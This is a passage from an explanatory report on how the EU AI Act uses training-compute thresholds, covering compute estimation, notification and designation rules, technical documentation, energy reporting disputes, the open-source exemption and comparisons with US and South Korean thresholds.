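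Including the parent's training compute would create a different problem, because one parent can supply data for dozens of small models. Each small model's count would include the full training compute of a frontier model, however weak the small model was. Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to work out what share of an auxiliary model's training compute contributes to the ability of the model it helps train.

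### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Providers use the EU SEND platform to notify the AI Office of models above the threshold. The European Commission says the platform keeps submissions confidential. When developers don't publish a model's training compute, outsiders rely on independent estimates, such as those from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of notable models.

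Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how Epoch estimates a model's training compute. If the developer has reported a figure, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's size and data, including only the active experts for a mixture of experts. If those details are missing, it multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and utilisation, and makes assumptions where data is missing. For example, OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, because a major company was training the model in 2020, and 30% utilisation. With a peak of 125 teraFLOP per second, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

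The assumed utilisation alone can determine whether a model appears to cross the threshold. Epoch considers 30% to 50% utilisation typical for large training runs. Using that range, an outsider who knew the hypothetical company's chips, number format and 35 days of training could estimate anywhere from 0.9 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models with known compute to fit a curve of how scores rise with compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Epoch checks the curves by holding back some of the scores and testing whether the estimates remain reasonable. It can also limit the comparison to models of similar training efficiency, since a developer with better methods would otherwise appear to have used more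 compute than it did.

Epoch labels each entry with one of three confidence levels, each corresponding to a 90% confidence interval. The last column below shows these intervals for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Margin | Typical basis | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Reported details, or only utilisation assumed | 0.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 |
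| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further assumptions, such as the number format | 0.2 × 10^25 to 20 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 0.06 × 10^25 to 62 × 10^25 |

All three ranges include the threshold. A Confident estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its whole range to lie above the threshold, and a Speculative one would have to exceed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The label reflects the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than the label suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labelled Speculative because Epoch inferred its hardware and training time from second-hand reports.

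Epoch's main compute figure includes pre-training and any existing model that the developer built on. Epoch records fine-tuning separately, whereas the Commission's cumulative total includes it. A model that Epoch lists just below 10^25 FLOP may therefore be above the EU threshold, even if Epoch's estimate is exactly right.

### How many developers publish the figure

The available counts of disclosure are low and cover different groups of models. Two of the 13 companies in the 2025 index (15%), IBM and Writer, gave Wan and colleagues their final training compute. Islam and Zaman found that two of the 41 downloadable models in their sample (5%) were fully documented.

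The developers that use the most compute appear to almost never report it directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that draws on Epoch's database as of February 2026, states that American models in recent years have not directly reported their training compute. IBM and Writer, both American, are exceptions, but the statement fits the largest American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these values (P, D and L in the two formulas), outsiders must rely on second-hand reports or benchmark scores to estimate compute.

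Gaps in reporting distort the public picture of how AI is developing. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates model growth because leading developers stopped reporting the number. Estimated training compute kept rising over the same period, but some of those estimates come from benchmark scores. Using them to show that more compute produces better scores would be circular, and Epoch advises leaving them out of such analyses.

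## What a compute threshold triggers

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates certain kinds of output usually counts as general-purpose. Its provider must keep a technical file, give documentation to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

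### The two EU thresholds

Article 51 of the Act sets the higher threshold. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from European Commission guidelines that do not bind the courts. The Commission calls it part of an "indicative criterion", which also requires the model to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

A model can meet both parts of the criterion and still fall outside the rules, and one of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion, because it generates none of the listed outputs. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

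According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's consultation draft set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 FLOP after deciding that its example models below that level were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. By the 6 · P · D shortcut, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion after 1.7 trillion, so many small commercial models exceed the threshold.

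Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs far more. In December 2024, the European Commission cited an estimate of tens of millions of euros. Performing 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about €14 million at an assumed rental price of €2 per chip-hour.

The 10^25 figure is a proxy for a legal test that contains no number. A model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to rise as models improve. The threshold changes only when the Commission changes it, so over time it matches the legal test less closely.

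### From estimate to notification

A provider should estimate a model's cumulative compute before it starts the large pre-training run. The Commission reasons that companies have to reserve chips in advance and so already know roughly how much compute they will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after it knows the model will cross the threshold. A company that settled its plans a month before training would have to notify the Commission by about two weeks before the run began.

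If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's total compute, including after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later rounds of reinforcement learning add to the total and can push a model over the threshold months after customers started using it.

In the notification, the provider reports the compute figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it estimated the figure, including any approximations. The estimate may be less precise than two digits suggest, because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

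### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises adding details like the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects the model's capabilities.

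The legal test is tied to the most advanced models, so this argument should become easier to make over time for a model just above 10^25 FLOP. A company with a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model and benchmark scores well below the leaders' would have a reasonable case in 2026 that it might not have had in 2023. Its duties would still apply while the Commission decides. It also could not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

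If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be misleading.

### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This is the main way to apply the systemic-risk rules to a very capable model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users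 in the EU have access to the model. In its FAQ on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

A provider that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case the duties apply retroactively from the date the model met the threshold, and the Commission can impose a fine.

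### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published one. Its official page for the provision, *Article 52*, has the text as amended in July 2026 and links to the guidelines, but not to a list. The Commission's page for providers, which explains how to notify the Commission of a model, does not mention a list either.

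Lack of information is an unlikely reason. In a statement on its enforcement powers, the European Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025. The Act allows the Commission to protect trade secrets in the list, but a list of names alone would reveal little more than that each model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which outsiders already assume about most leading models.

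Without the list, outsiders have to work out who owes the extra duties. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, for example, classes OpenAI's Luna and Sol as models with systemic risk because of their size, technical advances and position at the frontier. That judgment is sensible, but OpenAI could dispute it, and readers have no official record to check it against. Enforcement is similarly hard to follow. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on safety in August 2026 but has not published the names of the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, has since confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese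 companies were among the firms it questioned about safety or copyright.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed figure would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

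The hypothetical model from the section on counting compute has 200 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 3.3 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. A company whose modification does qualify has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes in its guidelines that the modified one does too, and expects the company to notify it and take on the extra duties.

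The rule covers only firms other than the model's original developer. Orrick notes that the consultation draft left open whether a developer's own fine-tuning could create a new model, but the final guidelines rule this out.

The one-third test depends on the original model's training compute, which the provider seldom publishes and does not have to give to downstream providers. If the modifying company neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. These fallbacks can be far stricter than the rule they replace. For an original model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true limit would be 3 × 10^24, but the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly ninety times lower. A company whose modification used 0.4% of the original compute would exceed the fallback, and so could take on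 legal duties only because the original provider did not disclose its figure. A company relying on the fallback also needs to know whether the original model carries systemic risk, which it could check if the missing list were available.

### Thresholds outside the EU

Most other jurisdictions that use compute thresholds set them at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The number first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report large training runs to the US government. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, but state legislators and the South Korean government later adopted the same figure.

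| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Further conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 | Provider can contest; Commission can designate models below it | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| United States, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Rescinded on 20 January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Fuller duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
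| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Aimed at developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Advanced technology and a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25, triggers extra duties for its provider only in the EU. The American and South Korean rules also use criteria besides compute. The revenue test in California and New York spares a university or start-up with low revenue even if it carries out a very large training run, whereas the EU presumption applies to any provider regardless of revenue.

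The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, while the American texts also count integer operations. This makes little difference today because developers train almost entirely with floating-point numbers. Whether the rules cover distilled models matters more. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would address a gap in the EU rules, which do not count the parent model's training compute. California's law requires companies above its threshold to publish a safety framework and report on new models, and New York's law imposes similar duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

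### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Even the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Her reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

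One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. The 6 · P · D shortcut gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so the better model took about a fifth of the compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though it could be anywhere from five to 14. At the eight-month rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10^23 by September 2025.

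Hooker also objects that a model's total training compute doesn't reflect the ability it gains from distillation or from using more compute when it answers. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* similarly argues that an efficient model below the EU threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. In their view, compute should identify the models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself decide which safeguards a developer needs. They value it mainly for practical reasons. Compute is a single number that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can in principle verify. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

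Regulators would have to wait longer for alternatives to compute, since benchmark scores require a trained model and user numbers come only after release. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field develops, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to use other measures alongside compute, so the two papers differ less on policy than their titles suggest.

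The argument for using compute as a first filter is much stronger when the threshold catches weak models than when it misses capable ones. Regulators can clear a weak model after some testing and paperwork, but the threshold gives them no reason to examine a model that falls below it. In the EU, the designation procedure can capture missed models, but only if the Commission or its Scientific Panel learns enough about them to act. The case for relying on compute therefore gets weaker as distillation and efficient training improve, unless regulators put more effort into finding capable models by other means.

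The Commission has looked for alternatives to compute thresholds. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated outside experts who wrote six reports on how to categorise models. The guidelines still use compute for now, but leave open the option of using benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

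OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model that Epoch AI believes was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025, with about two announced each month during 2024. These are outside estimates with wide margins of error, and they cover only announced models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

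Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expect each year to add more models than the last. Their range for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 45 to 148, so adopting it would delay the growth but not stop it. A relative threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, according to their median forecast.

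The number of companies is much smaller than the number of models, since each large developer releases several. Virkkunen said about ten firms received the Commission's safety questions. The number of companies may matter more than the number of models to an AI Office with limited staff, because one safety team and one set of procedures often cover all of a developer's models. But each model still needs its own notification and risk assessment.

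### The review of the EU threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

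The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that work on the criteria for designating models had lower priority on the same internal list. It was unclear whether that meant no new criteria in 2026. The two tasks belong together because a higher threshold leaves more models that can be covered only by designation.

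By April 2026, experts and governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the threshold, and no delegated act appears to have done so. It is still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

Part of the difficulty is that technical progress can justify either raising or lowering the threshold. It should rise with the size of the largest training runs if the aim is to cover the most advanced models, but fall if the aim is to cover any model that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, because reaching that level of ability takes less compute every year. The Act's definition implies the first aim, and governments that want a higher threshold also favour it.

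Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would align it with those in California, New York and South Korea, but would also reduce what developers have to disclose. The Commission would lose its advance notice of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, except for any it designated. Providers of open-source models in that range could regain the exemption from keeping a technical file, which the Act denies to models with systemic risk. A company that had contested the presumption of systemic risk for a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer need to do so.

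## The technical file on a model under the EU AI Act

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to draw up a technical file on the model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. This duty applies even if training used far less than 10^25 FLOP. The file must describe how the provider trained and tested the model, and include the results of its evaluation. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must also give downstream providers separate documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do.

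Annex XI requires the technical file to cover at least the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data, training compute and energy consumption. Providers supply these details "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to the text reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, so a start-up can reasonably write less than OpenAI. For models with systemic risk, the annex adds evaluations and adversarial testing, which the EU Code of Practice covers in its safety chapter. Annex XII sets the minimum information that model providers must give downstream providers. It omits compute and energy but adds practical details, such as how the model works with other software.

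### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for both sets of documents. Signatories must record all the information listed on the form but may use their own layout. Boxes beside each item show which of three audiences it is for. Downstream providers receive their items without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office requests them.

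| Group | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it builds on, proof of authenticity | Same | Same, without proof of authenticity |
| Architecture and size | Architecture, design choices, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, exact number of parameters | Same, but a range for the number of parameters and no maximum input or output sizes | Architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, a range for the number of parameters |
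| Distribution | Channels and level of access in the EU, licence, extra assets such as training code | Channels, level of access and licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, extra assets |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable types of AI system | Same | Same, plus integration instructions and required hardware and software |
| Training process | Main stages and methods, reasons for key choices | Same | Nothing |
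| Data | Types, origin, selection, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias, amount to two significant figures | Same, but amount to one significant figure | Types, origin and cleaning |
| Training compute | FLOP to two significant figures, days of training, chip-days, method of estimation | Order of magnitude, a range for training time, method of estimation | Nothing |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours used in training, compute for a sample task after training, methods | Same | Nothing |

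The form recommends short answers, with 20 words on the architecture, 300 on how the provider obtained and selected its data, and 400 on the training process. Three hundred words is enough to name the main methods used to build a dataset of trillions of tokens, but an official who wants to know how the provider treated a particular source will have to ask for more detail.

The form has no field for test results or known weaknesses, although Article 53(1)(a) includes evaluation results in the technical file and the downstream documentation is supposed to explain the model's limitations. A hospital software company that receives only the items on the form will learn which uses the developer intended, but not how often the model gets a drug dose wrong. Signatories promise to answer requests for more information, but the company has to know what to ask for.

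Annex XII lists the number of parameters, but the form gives downstream providers only one of eight ranges, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. The top of that range is five times the bottom, so it is a poor basis for estimating running costs or energy use.

### How the file moves

A signatory must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the market. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025, archived by AGORA) then commits the signatory to publishing contact details for requests, updating the documentation when relevant facts change, protecting it from unintended alteration and keeping old versions until ten years after the model's release. If a company rewrites its account of its training data after a lawsuit, the AI Office can ask for the earlier account as well.

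Article 54 of the Act requires the EU representative of a company based outside the Union to keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. EU inspectors should therefore be able to obtain an American developer's file even if they cannot reach its engineers.

The AI Office does not routinely collect these files, but sets a deadline whenever it requests one. National authorities must go through the Office to get information about a model, which they typically need to assess a high-risk system that another company has built on it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. The Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's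 first requests for information* interprets them as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

A downstream provider that needs more than the standard items can ask the model's provider. Signatories commit to supplying the information it needs to understand the model and comply with the Act, subject to protection of trade secrets. They commit to doing so within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

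None of the file becomes public unless the provider publishes it. The separate training-data summary is the only account of a model's contents that Article 53 requires providers to publish. The Code encourages signatories to consider releasing more, but Dalerci and colleagues found that developers seldom publish the items on compute and energy.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a provider must have a file yet. Later versions from one large pre-training run count as the same model, so a product that a company launches as new in December 2026 may still fall under the August 2027 deadline for older models. The European Commission acknowledges that settling the question may require technical details that are not public.

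### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the information they strictly need, must secure it against intrusion and must delete it once they no longer need it. Under the European Commission's (2025) transparency chapter, each request must also state its legal basis and purpose.

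Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. It gives no comparable access to journalists, academics or people harmed by a model.

These protections answer much of the trade-secret objection to disclosure, but they also make it hard for the public to judge how well the AI Office uses its information. If the Office overlooks an implausible figure, nobody outside will see it and complain.

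### What the AI Office learns and the public does not

The hypothetical model from the section on counting compute took 35 days to train on 10,000 H100 chips. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of servers and cooling, training uses 8,400 megawatt-hours. The form would distribute this figure and the model's other details as follows.

| Fact | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider | Public |
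|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.0 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion | Nothing |
| Amount of data | 1.0 × 10^13 tokens | 1 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing | Only what the training-data summary gives |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training time | 35 days; 350,000 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training energy | 8,400 MWh | 8,400 MWh | Nothing | Nothing |

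The AI Office can check these figures against one another. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if training made a single pass through the data, which the description of the training process should show. At full speed, 350,000 H100 chip-days would produce about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reported total implies 40% utilisation, well within the usual range.

Suppose the company reported 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below the threshold for systemic risk. The chip-days would then imply only 20% utilisation, which is low but possible. The company would also have to understate its parameters or its data to make the other calculation agree. A complete file therefore makes a false figure harder to sustain, although a company willing to falsify every entry could still produce a consistent file.

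A national authority can't do these checks as precisely, because it sees only the order of magnitude of the compute figure, which may not show whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP. But the form gives national authorities the same energy figure as the AI Office. An official who correctly guessed the type of chip, its power use and its utilisation could work back from 8,400 megawatt-hours to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute figure is rounded to protect a trade secret, the energy figure partly defeats that purpose.

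The written answers may be more useful to the AI Office than the numbers. In them, the developer explains why it made its main design choices, how it acquired rights to data it got from others, and how it looked for child sexual abuse material and unlawfully processed personal data. The Office can compare these methods across companies that don't publish them, and could then ask a company with unusually weak filtering to explain why.

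For a model without systemic risk, however, the form gives the Office little information about performance or harm. It contains no test scores, user numbers or record of failures. The file is much more useful for establishing how a company made a model than for judging whether anyone should rely on it.

### The dispute over energy reporting

The Act and the Code differ on what a provider must do when it does not know how much energy its model consumed. Annex XI of the Act requires a known or estimated figure and allows the provider to base an estimate on the computational resources it used. The Code's form lets a provider enter "N/A" if it cannot make an estimate because it lacks critical information from a compute or hardware supplier, but the provider must then describe what is missing.

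A provider that rents chips may not have access to the data centre's electricity records. But the same form requires it to report chip-days by type of chip, which is most of what it needs to estimate its energy use roughly. The 8,400 megawatt-hour estimate above used chip-days and one assumption about power. A provider that can complete the compute section should rarely need to leave the energy section blank.

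Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about this exception to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports his argument that the exception violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable. When he raised concerns earlier, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* says the resulting inquiry began on 19 February 2026.

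The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* shows that the inquiry also covered whether the Commission would approve the Code by an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested. The amendments of July 2026 removed that option. On 8 October, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Her encouragement is not binding, so the Commission can leave the exception in place.

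In its 2026 question-and-answer guidance, the European Commission defends the Code's approach as temporary. If a signatory cannot provide an estimate, the AI Office will make its own from the available information on compute, with help from scientific literature, the Scientific Panel and a Commission study of energy-efficient AI. This fallback is sensible for the regulator, but it moves estimation from the company that trained the model to an office with far less information about it.

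The Commission could adopt a delegated act setting a common method for measuring energy. But in February 2026 LexisNexis reported that an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among its "de-prioritised" items for the year, and no such act appears to have followed. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation that will inform a measurement framework and a possible energy and emissions label. Until there is a common method, companies may differ on whether to include cooling in their figures.

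The existing rules also cover some energy use poorly. For a model in use, providers must report on the form the compute needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, but not the energy or the number of tasks. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024) identified seven ambiguities and loopholes in the Act's climate disclosures. One is that providers of high-risk systems must document computational resources but have no explicit duty to disclose energy consumption.

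Outsiders have trouble finding the missing information elsewhere. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports complained that EU rules keep figures for individual data centres secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*). It filed the complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

### The open-source exemption

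A provider does not have to keep the technical file or prepare the downstream documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and meets further conditions. Anyone must be able to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not monetise the model. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not need a representative in the EU.

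A model needs more than downloadable weights to qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. Providers that do qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, because the weights do not show what data went into a model or whether its developer respected copyright.

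Published weights reveal a model's exact size and architecture, so the public may learn more about those features of an open model than a national authority learns about those of a closed one. The weights do not show how much compute or energy training took, and a provider that qualifies for the exemption does not have to record those figures in a technical file.

An open model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is exempt from the technical file, but the AI Office would normally use that file to check that the model is below the threshold. The Office can ask the provider for the figure, and a provider that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission. But if a developer claims that its model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the Office may have to reconstruct the total from whatever records the developer chose to keep.

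### Who signed the Code

Twenty-one companies had signed all three chapters of the Code by September 2026, according to a copy of the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear, so a small firm missing from the list may still have signed.

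xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, on the grounds that it restricts innovation. TechInformed noted soon after the Code's publication that no Chinese companies were on the list, and the 2026 list still lacks major Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

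A provider that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still keep a technical file. Meta, which did not sign, must document a closed model's compute and energy just as Google, a signatory, must, but Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach satisfies the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Reuters reports in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) that companies outside the Code also lose the legal certainty it offers signatories.

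A provider that has not signed the Code may have some advantages. For example, it has not promised to answer a downstream provider within 14 days, although the Act still requires it to supply adequate documentation. It may be worse off on energy, because it cannot justify an "N/A" by citing its own adherence to the Code.

### Smaller developers on Hugging Face

The companies on the Commission's list have lawyers to interpret these rules. Many smaller developers publish their models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and applications. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for signs of how these developers were responding to the Act one month after the Commission's powers to fine providers took effect.

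The researchers collected the public material they could retrieve from the platform for projects created up to 2 September 2026. They retrieved about 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and more than 70 million messages recording changes to projects. They searched this material for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two people independently classified the 3,332 matches, agreed on 96% of them and resolved the rest by discussion. They discarded more than half of the matches, many because "AIA" meant something else, such as the code for the Arosi language.

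Only 1,394 description pages, or 0.033%, referred to the Act in a relevant way. About 81% of those said either that the project complied or who was responsible for compliance, often in a sentence or two. They rarely explained how the developer had met a requirement. A buyer who reads that users must comply with the AI Act learns that the developer knows about the law, but gets nothing to use in a compliance file.

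Nine pages claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One developer mistook the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for a threshold in the Act itself. The study also found 15 discussions that alleged violations. One user had started ten of them, and others had reported that user as spam in three discussions. Informal policing by users seems unlikely to make up for missing documentation.

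There was some evidence that the Act had changed what developers offer. In one discussion, a project's owners said they had retired the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026.

The 0.033% figure is not a compliance rate. Most projects on the platform are probably too narrow, or change someone else's model too little, to make their developers providers of general-purpose models. The search also missed pages in languages other than English and developers who met a requirement without naming the Act. Because the technical file is confidential, a developer that had prepared one would have little reason to mention it.

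Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some developers may be relying on the open-source exemption, perhaps mistakenly. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form, and a model with no licence at all cannot meet the exemption's first condition. They recommend that the platform automatically check whether a project needs documentation and offer a template. A prompt to choose a valid licence at upload would probably help a developer without a legal department more than further EU guidelines would.

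## The public summary of training data

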